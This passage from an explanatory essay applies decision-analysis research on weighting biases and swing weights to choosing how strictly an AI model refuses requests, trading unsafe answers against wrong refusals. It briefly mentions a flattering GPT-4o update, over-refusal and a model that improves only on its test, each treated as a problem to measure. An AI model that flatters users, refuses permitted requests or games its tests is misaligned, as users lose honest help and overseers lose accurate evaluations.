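The way an analyst divides objectives into attributes can also change the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. The parts described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that spelling something out makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

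Jacobi and Hobbs offer a more specific explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They propose that people start by giving every item in a group equal weight and then adjust too little. Suppose a developer cares equally about harm and helpfulness but has four tests of harm (weapons, fraud, self-harm and harassment) and one of over-refusal. Equal weights would be 0.2 each, while the weights that match the developer's values are 0.125 for each harm test and 0.5 for over-refusal. If the developer adjusts only halfway, harm gets 0.65 in total and over-refusal gets 0.35, so harm counts for almost twice as much even though the developer values the two equally.

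In the forestry example, splitting an indicator changed the outcome because the agency averaged the columns. Here the developer can choose any weights but still tends towards equal ones.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that group averages can't show how individuals behave. If one person gives harm a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, although neither weights the two objectives equally. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an attribute can raise or lower its weight. One explanation it suggests is that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strong their preferences are.

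A particular developer therefore may not favor the objective with more tests, but the layout can still affect the weights in either direction. To check, a developer could merge the harm tests into one row, weight the list again on another day, and see whether the total weight for harm changes.

Sometimes people choose equal weights deliberately. Montibeller helped Britain's environment department build a tool for ranking threats to animal health. In their answers, the policy makers gave clearly different weights to the effects on public health, animal welfare, wider society and trade, with public health the highest. But the department put the tool into use in 2009 with a weight of 25% for each, because officials would have found it politically difficult to justify different weights. Montibeller calls this an example of the equalizing bias, a tendency to give everything similar weight, though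 it looks more like a political decision than an error in judgment. Anyone who saw only the finished tool could easily mistake the equal weights for a neutral starting point.

### When the measure replaces the goal

Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal. Someone who overweights emissions may still know that emissions matter because they cause illness, but a manager who surrogates stops asking what the measure is for. BP's executives came close to this when they took a falling injury rate as evidence that the Texas City refinery was safe.

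A likely mechanism is attribute substitution, in which a person answers a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing. Smith, Son and colleagues (2007) warn engineers about it in *Ameliorating Mental Mistakes in Tradeoff Studies*, using a survey that asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question did. This shows that a number fresh in someone's mind can influence a broader judgment made moments later. It doesn't show that a manager who works with a measure for years will forget the goal, though a weekly report would keep the number fresh.

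People may also give more weight to considerations expressed as numbers than to those described in words. *Does counting change what counts* (2024) reports 21 experiments in which over 23,000 participants made choices about hiring, donations, policy and consumer purchases. When one consideration was given as a number and another in words, people tended to favor the option that was better on the numerical one. The researchers attribute this to the ease of comparing numbers. The tendency was more likely in people who felt comfortable with numbers, which presumably includes most people who build AI systems.

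OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this pattern, since the company gave good test results more weight than its testers' vague unease. This is a single case, and the company may have had other reasons to trust its tests. An easy precaution would be to have testers rate their unease on a scale with described levels, so that the ratings appear in the same table as the benchmark scores.

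### Applying the findings to AI scores

None of these experiments asked people to weigh harmful compliance against over-refusal, so the claim that people who set AI metrics make the same mistakes is an inference. They may do better than students because they know their tests well and have more time. They may also do worse because they have much less evidence on how a one-point change in harmful compliance affects people than officials have on how pollution affects health.

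Fischer and colleagues compared a proxy with cost, a fundamental attribute, whereas both of the developer's scores are proxies. If the developer overweights both by the same factor, the errors cancel in the comparison between them, but they don't cancel if one proxy is weaker. Suppose the developer considers harm and lost help equally important. Moving harmful compliance across its range changes actual harm by 20% of the range the developer has in mind, and moving over-refusal across its range changes lost help by 60% of the corresponding range. The correct weights are then 0.25 for harmful compliance and 0.75 for over-refusal, but a developer who goes by general importance will use 0.5 for each.

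Harmful compliance is probably the weaker proxy in most cases because it is further from its objective, which suggests that developers tend to give it too much weight. They may give it too little where the worst outcomes are extreme. If one unsafe answer in ten million helped someone kill thousands of people, the average harm per answer could be far larger than a weight based on a developer's general attitude to safety would reflect. Developers need a forecast to tell which case applies.

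People who choose metrics also usually act for someone else, such as a company or its users. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, studied how well people apply values that are not their own. In one of their two studies, 80 business students chose ski trips for an imaginary company. Bar graphs showed how much the company valued price, snow, slopes, travel time and night life, and the students earned more if their answers matched those values. They still made systematic errors, which varied with the form of the question. When students named the price that would make two trips equally good, they gave price far too much weight.

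The usual way to elicit w is to ask developers how many points of over-refusal they would accept to reduce harmful compliance by one point. If developers answer as the students did, they will give over-refusal too much weight, and their figure for w will be too low. Asking how many points of harmful compliance they would accept to reduce over-refusal by one point should produce the opposite error. If a developer's answers imply a w of 2 on the first question and 6 on the second, the true figure is probably somewhere in between, and neither answer deserves much confidence.

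### Predicting the objectives first

Montibeller recommends avoiding the proxy bias by using natural or constructed attributes. This is good advice, but even experienced analysts can't always follow it. In a project he worked on for two United Nations agencies, experts ranked types of low-moisture food, such as cereals and nuts, by overall impact. The four criteria were international trade, burden of disease, vulnerabilities from consumption, and vulnerabilities from production. One attribute for vulnerabilities from consumption was the average serving in grams per day, which is a proxy.

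The alternative is to predict the objectives from the attributes and weight only the objectives, as in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*. In simulations, this produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there were few attributes and objectives. That exception matters for a developer with two scores and two objectives, because with so few weights to set, a rough predictive model may add as much error as it removes. The main reason to use one anyway is the pollution experiment, which suggests that people err in a consistent direction when they weight proxies directly.

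This example uses invented figures to show how a developer might derive w. Each month the assistant receives 100,000 harmful requests and a million harmless requests that look alarming. One point of harmful compliance means 1,000 more unsafe answers, and the developer estimates that two of these lead to someone being hurt. One point of over-refusal means 10,000 more refusals, and one in 50 of these leaves a person without help they needed, or 200 people. The developer judges that one person hurt is as bad as 300 people going without help. So w is (2 × 300)/200, or 3, and the best choice is setting B.

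The estimate of two injuries per 1,000 unsafe answers is probably the weakest of these figures. If the true number is 0.5, w falls to 0.75 and setting A is best. If it is 4, w rises to 6 and setting C is best. Two colleagues with the same values could therefore disagree about which of the three settings is best. They would do better to investigate what people do with unsafe answers than to argue about how much safety matters.

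## Choosing and recording the operating point

A developer choosing among settings A, B and C can follow seven steps: list the objectives, convert each score into expected consequences, state a trade-off between them, test how much the choice depends on the conversion, decide, record the reasons, and set conditions for reopening the choice. Converting the scores first lets the developer weigh consequences for people instead of the scores themselves, which avoids the overweighting that Fischer and colleagues found. The developer's figures below are again invented.

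### From scores to people

The developer starts with two fundamental objectives: fewer people hurt, and fewer people going without help they need. It is worth trying to double this list first, because people tend to miss objectives that matter to them. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, describes a 20-member committee that advised on water flows at a hydroelectric plant on the Alouette River in British Columbia. Besides flooding, recreation, the river's health and costs, the members listed flexibility and learning as an objective. Their plan therefore included continuing studies of the river and a council to act on the results. A developer who values learning might prefer a setting that is easy to reverse.

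To convert the scores, the developer needs to know how many requests of each kind the assistant receives. Suppose it receives 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 borderline harmless ones a day.

| Setting | Unsafe answers a day | Wrong refusals a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 200 |
| B | 20 | 600 |
| C | 10 | 1,600 |

Moving from A to B avoids 20 unsafe answers and adds 400 wrong refusals, or 20 wrong refusals for each unsafe answer avoided. Moving from B to C avoids another 10 unsafe answers and adds 1,000 wrong refusals, or 100 for each unsafe answer avoided.

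If only 100 of the day's requests are harmful, the three settings give 4, 2 and 1 unsafe answers. The number of extra refusals for each unsafe answer avoided rises to 200 between the first and second settings and to 1,000 between the second and third, although the benchmark scores don't change. The best setting depends on how many refusals the developer would accept to avoid one unsafe answer.

| Refusals accepted per unsafe answer avoided | Best setting with 1,000 harmful requests a day | Best setting with 100 |
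| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A | A |
| 50 | B | A |
| 150 | C | A |
| 500 | C | B |
| 2,000 | C | C |

A company that would accept 150 refusals should therefore choose a setting for each product, using C for a public chatbot that attracts 1,000 harmful requests a day and A for a product with the same number of borderline requests but only 100 harmful ones.

An unsafe answer is still only a step towards harm. If one in 100 leads to someone getting hurt, each price per person protected is 100 times higher: 2,000 refusals for the move from A to B and 10,000 for the move from B to C. Most refusals do little damage either. If one in 50 leaves a person without help they needed, those prices are equivalent to 40 and 200 people going without help. Over 100 days, with 1,000 harmful requests a day, the developer can expect these results:

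| Setting | People hurt | People without needed help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 400 |
| B | 20 | 1,200 |
| C | 10 | 3,200 |

The conversion assumes that unsafe answers are equally dangerous in all three settings, so the developer should read some of the answers that a stricter setting blocks. If the blocked answers are mostly mild, the number of people hurt under the three settings might be 40, 35 and 30. Moving from A to B would then protect five people but leave 800 more without help, or 160 for each person protected instead of 40.

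Showing the settings side by side also helps, because few people know whether an over-refusal rate of, say, 3% is good. Gregory describes a similar problem in an experiment where people said how much they would pay for two music dictionaries, one with more entries and the other in better condition. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. When separate groups each saw only one, the one in better condition got the higher average offer, probably because few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

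### Asking for the trade-off

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that stop people from stating useful trade-offs. One is saying that an objective is "more important" than another without giving amounts. Suppose a manager says that preventing injuries is ten times as important as preventing lost help. The manager's colleagues could all agree and still want different settings, because the statement can be interpreted in more than one way. If it means that one injury is as bad as ten people going without help, the best setting is A. If it means that going from 40 injuries to 10 is worth ten times as much as going from 3,200 people without help to 400, then one injury is as bad as about 933 people going without help, and the best setting is C.

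In swing weighting, the developer compares specific amounts of change in each objective. It imagines a setting with the worst result on both, 40 people hurt and 3,200 without help, and decides which it would rather improve to the best level in the table. Suppose it would rather reduce the number of people hurt to 10. That change gets 100 points, and the developer then rates the other change, from 3,200 people without help to 400, relative to it, giving it, say, 90.

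The weights are 100/190 for injuries and 90/190 for lost help, or about 0.53 and 0.47. Each injury prevented is worth 100/30 points and each person who gets help is worth 90/2,800 points, so the developer considers one injury as bad as about 104 people going without help.

These weights are valid only for these ranges. If the developer drops C from the list, the possible improvements shrink to 20 fewer injuries and 800 more people helped. The weight on injuries should then rise from 0.53 to 0.72, even though the developer's values have not changed. It is therefore safer to record the trade-off between people injured and people helped than to record the weights. According to *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, the most common mistake that decision analysts report comes from ignoring ranges.

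Because people adjust too little for ranges even with swing weights, the developer should check the answer with a differently worded question. Gregory recommends even swaps, which make two options equal on one objective so that only the other is left to compare. Setting A has 40 people hurt and 400 without help. The developer asks how many more people it would accept leaving without help to reduce the injuries to 20, B's level. If the answer is 2,000, A is as good as an imaginary setting with 20 people hurt and 2,400 without help. B is better because it has 20 people hurt and 1,200 without help. The answer also implies that one injury is as bad as leaving 100 people without help, which is close enough to 104 for the developer to settle on 100.

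The developer may find these questions unpleasant, but that is a poor reason to stop asking them, since discomfort can come from facing trade-offs more fully. In an experiment reported in a paper Gregory co-wrote, with two groups of about fifty adults, those who got fuller information about values and trade-offs felt more stress than those who got less encouragement to face them.

Adding caution at several steps can also distort the result. Suppose the developer's best estimate is that one unsafe answer in 200 hurts someone, but to be safe it uses one in 100 and also raises the trade-off from 100 to 250. Together, these changes switch the choice from B to C. The developer may have good reason to be cautious, but it should add the caution once, where colleagues can see it.

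### When adding up is too simple

With a trade-off of 100, the total loss over 100 days is 100 times the number of people hurt plus the number without help. That gives 4,400 for A, 3,200 for B and 4,200 for C, so B is best. Under this formula, the fortieth injury is as bad as the first, and a good enough result on one objective can make up for any bad result on the other.

In *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, Simone Langhans and Judit Lienert tested whether experts accept four such assumptions. These were that a few objectives are enough, that each unit of improvement is worth the same, that the weighted results can be added up, and that people are indifferent to risk. Langhans and Lienert interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer about restoring the lower Wigger, a Swiss river that engineers had straightened. Each expert gave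 two interviews of two to five hours.

The experts mostly rejected all four. Each wanted between 54 and 93 objectives, while similar projects often use five to ten. They gave 74 continuous value functions, which show how much each level of a measure is worth, and 81% of these were nonlinear. For a fish called the nase, going from none to 300 adults was worth as much as going from 300 to 2,000, because a population needs a minimum number to survive.

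In 37 of 49 cases, the experts also preferred a multiplicative formula to an additive one. If fish are in a very bad state and the small animals on the riverbed are in a very good one, an equally weighted sum puts biodiversity in the middle, while a multiplicative formula puts it lower. The three experts who answered questions about risk were never risk-neutral. They avoided risk when the river was in a poor or a good state, and one was willing to gamble when it was in between.

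This is good evidence of what the six experts thought, but not that the simplifications lead to bad decisions. Langhans and Lienert mention studies of water infrastructure and hospital wastewater where most value functions were also curved, but assuming straight lines would not have changed most rankings substantially. The engineer knew that a sum misrepresents objectives that depend on each other, but still preferred it because it is more transparent and harder to manipulate. The experts also disagreed more about the extra number the multiplicative formula requires than about ordinary weights. Their answers differed by at least 0.4 in 41% of cases for the extra number and 14% for the weights.

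Detailed analysis also costs money. Langhans and Lienert estimate that it would have added about 20% to the cost of a 500,000 Swiss franc restoration on the river Töss, but only 3% to 6% to the cost of a 6 million franc restoration on the larger Thur.

The developer can start with the sum and test whether a more complicated view would change the choice. If every injury beyond the twentieth is twice as bad, A's total rises to 6,400 while B and C stay at 3,200 and 4,200, so B is still best.

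### How far the choice depends on the estimates

The table gives the total loss over 100 days for three possible rates at which unsafe answers hurt someone, still with a trade-off of 100.

| Unsafe answers that hurt someone | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,400 | 3,200 | 4,200 |
| 3 in 100 | 12,400 | 7,200 | 6,200 |

Each setting is best for one of the rates, but they differ in how far they can fall short at the others. B is never more than 1,000 worse than the best setting, whereas C can be 2,500 worse and A 6,200 worse. *Uncertainty of Air Pollution Cost Estimates* takes the same approach to emission limits and examines how large the cost to society would be if an error in the estimates led to the wrong choice.

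The developer can also calculate whether more research would be worthwhile. If the three rates are equally likely, B has the lowest average loss, about 3,930. A developer who knew the true rate could pick the best setting for it and reduce the average loss to 3,400. Perfect information is therefore worth about 530 over 100 days, where one unit is the loss from one person going without help. If B were the best setting at every plausible rate, the information would be worth nothing for this decision. Gregory points out that people often demand more data without asking whether it could change the choice.

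A formula covers the other estimates too. Let H be the number of harmful requests a day, N the number of borderline harmless ones, p the share of unsafe answers that hurt someone and q the share of wrong refusals that leave someone without needed help. Let V be the number of people going without help that the developer considers as bad as one injury. Then B is best when

qN/(pH) < V < 5qN/(pH).

A is best below this range and C above it. With the figures used here, the range runs from 40 to 200.

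Analysts often skip this kind of test. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment* found that fewer than a quarter of the studies it assessed followed good practice in discussing their assumptions and uncertainties. INCOSE, an organization of systems engineers, lists omitting sensitivity analysis and not using swing weights among the mistakes that can lead engineers to choose poor designs.

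### Hard limits

Some people would first cap the risk of a catastrophe, such as an assistant helping someone make a biological weapon, and then trade off the other objectives only among the settings that meet the cap.

Gregory describes psychological research on this unwillingness to make trade-offs. Jonathan Baron uses the term "protected values" for values that people will not trade for other things, especially money. Someone with a protected value may consider one violation as bad as a hundred. Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock study taboo trade-offs, in which even putting two things on the same scale seems to threaten the social order. If the developer asks someone with a protected value how many fewer refusals would justify one more answer about weapons, the person may decline to answer or give a meaningless number.

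A cap agreed beforehand also has a practical advantage, because it is harder to argue away than an estimate of expected loss. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people. If an unsafe answer has a one in a million chance of causing it, the expected loss is 0.1 deaths per answer, and if the chance is one in a billion, it is 0.0001. No one could tell from the available incident data which chance is right, so a developer under commercial pressure could choose whichever gave the convenient result.

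Critics reply that a cap is itself a trade-off. The US Clean Air Act requires regulators to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". "Health-Based Environmental Standards", in *Resources*, objects that most pollutants probably have no safe level, since less pollution almost always means less risk. Any limit above zero therefore accepts some harm, presumably because removing it would cost too much. Bill Pedersen, a lawyer who handles Clean Air Act cases, argues that rules against considering costs mean that one institution has already weighed the costs and others should not second-guess it. He concedes there is a substantial argument for letting Congress decide that some goals are worth any likely cost.

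A cap on the overall harmful compliance rate would be crude for the developer. A 1% cap rules out A and B, so the developer must use C even if there are only 100 harmful requests a day and avoiding each unsafe answer requires 1,000 refusals. The cap excludes a model with a rate of 1.1% but provides no reason to prefer a rate of 0.5% to one of 1%. It also treats an insult the same as instructions for making a poison.

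A separate cap for weapons requests makes more sense, but the developer can measure only a proxy for the risk. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 500 test requests about weapons, its true rate on similar requests could still be about 0.6%, which at ten requests a day means one unsafe answer about every 17 days. If it gives none in 5,000 requests, the rate could still be about 0.06%, or one unsafe answer about every 167 days. Real attackers may also write requests unlike any in the test.

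Setting a cap requires someone to weigh harms against benefits, as the critics say, but a cap is still justified for a few kinds of request where the worst outcome is extreme and nobody can estimate its probability well. For those requests, it is better for accountable people to make the judgment once, carefully, than for each product team to make it again under a deadline. They should record the help lost to the cap, such as how many biology students it leaves without answers. They should also leave a margin, because an automated search tends to pick models that only just meet a limit.

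### The decision and its record

If B meets the cap on weapons requests, the developer can choose it, but should first look for a better option than the three on the list. If 600 of the 1,000 extra refusals in C come from one topic, such as medicine doses, a setting that is strict on every other topic might provide most of C's benefit with far fewer extra refusals.

The record should let someone who was not involved reconstruct the choice. It should include the estimates, the raw scores, the test versions, the rejected settings and any dissent. The developer can calculate how far each estimate could move before B stopped being the best choice.

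| Estimate | Value used | Who supplies it | Reopen the choice if it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests a day | 1,000 | Analysts sampling traffic | Below 400 or above 2,000 |
| Borderline harmless requests a day | 20,000 | Analysts sampling traffic | Below 10,000 or above 50,000 |
| Unsafe answers that hurt someone | 1 in 100 | Outside experts and incident reviewers | Below 1 in 250 or above 1 in 50 |
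| Wrong refusals that leave someone without needed help | 1 in 50 | Researchers surveying users | Below 1 in 100 or above 1 in 20 |
| People without help considered as bad as one injury | 100 | The executive accountable for the release | Below 40 or above 200 |

Each limit assumes that the other estimates stay the same. If harmful requests fell to 600 a day and only one unsafe answer in 150 hurt someone, A and B would be equally good, even though neither figure would have crossed its limit. The developer should therefore recalculate everything whenever one figure changes noticeably. The developer should also review the choice on a fixed date and whenever there is a new model, a new group of users or a new kind of jailbreak.

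*Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide from the US National Academies, lists failure to update facts, values and the understanding of a situation as one thing that derails good decisions. It also warns against "analysis paralysis". Written conditions for revisiting the choice help with both problems, since the developer can go ahead with B while knowing what would change its mind.

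### What an AI system can do

The National Academies separate competence on facts from competence on values, and AI systems can do much of the factual work. They can suggest missing objectives, sort a day's requests by type, read thousands of refusals and recalculate the table for any set of estimates. They can also ask the swing-weighting questions, point out conflicting answers and draft the record. People should check samples of this work, and a model should not be the only judge of its own answers.

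A person still has to supply V and the cap on catastrophic risk, and decide whose interests count. An AI system could predict what most users would say, and its prediction might be useful evidence, but someone has to accept responsibility for acting on it.

Some tasks require both factual and value judgments. For example, to label a refusal as wrong, an AI system needs a rule about which requests deserve an answer. If the system also writes that rule, it settles part of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness before anyone asks the developer. People should therefore write the rule and revisit it when they see hard cases.

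### Checking the choice in use

Incident reports are the most direct evidence, but they are sparse. If the estimates are right, B leads to 20 injuries in 100 days. If the developer hears about one in ten, it should expect two reports, with a 14% chance of getting none. If the true injury rate were twice as high, it would expect only four. A few months with few or no reports are therefore weak evidence that B is safe, though a single report can still reveal a kind of harm that nobody had listed. The developer should investigate each report and check whether A or C would have prevented the harm.

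Sampling traffic gives faster answers. If reviewers examine 400 borderline harmless requests and the assistant wrongly refuses 3% of them, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. That is enough to tell B's over-refusal rate from C's 8%, but not from a rate of 4%. Harmful compliance needs a larger sample. To measure a rate of 2% to within half a point, reviewers need about 3,000 harmful requests, or three days' worth. An AI system can do most of the labelling, with people checking a random sample.

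The setting can also change the traffic. People who get several needless refusals may stop asking about that topic, and their absence may lower the over-refusal rate. To detect this, the developer can track the number of requests on each topic and contact some of the people who stopped using the assistant after a refusal.

Gregory suggests trying several approaches on a small, reversible scale and monitoring the results. The developer could give C to a random 2% of users for a week, who would send about 2,800 borderline harmless requests in that time. C would refuse about 224 of these, compared with 84 under B. Asking both groups whether they found help elsewhere would improve the estimate of q. This trial adds little risk of unsafe answers because C is the stricter setting, but a trial of A would need more care.

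The developer should also keep one measure out of training and out of the choice among settings, as Anthropic did with its hidden benchmarks. The developer might ask people outside the training team to write 500 new harmful and 500 new harmless requests every few months, and report the results only to the executive accountable for the release. If harmful compliance falls from 2% to 1% on the usual test but stays at 2% on comparable new requests, the assistant has probably improved only on the test. Once the training team starts adjusting the model to do better on the new requests, those requests no longer provide an independent check, and the developer needs another set.
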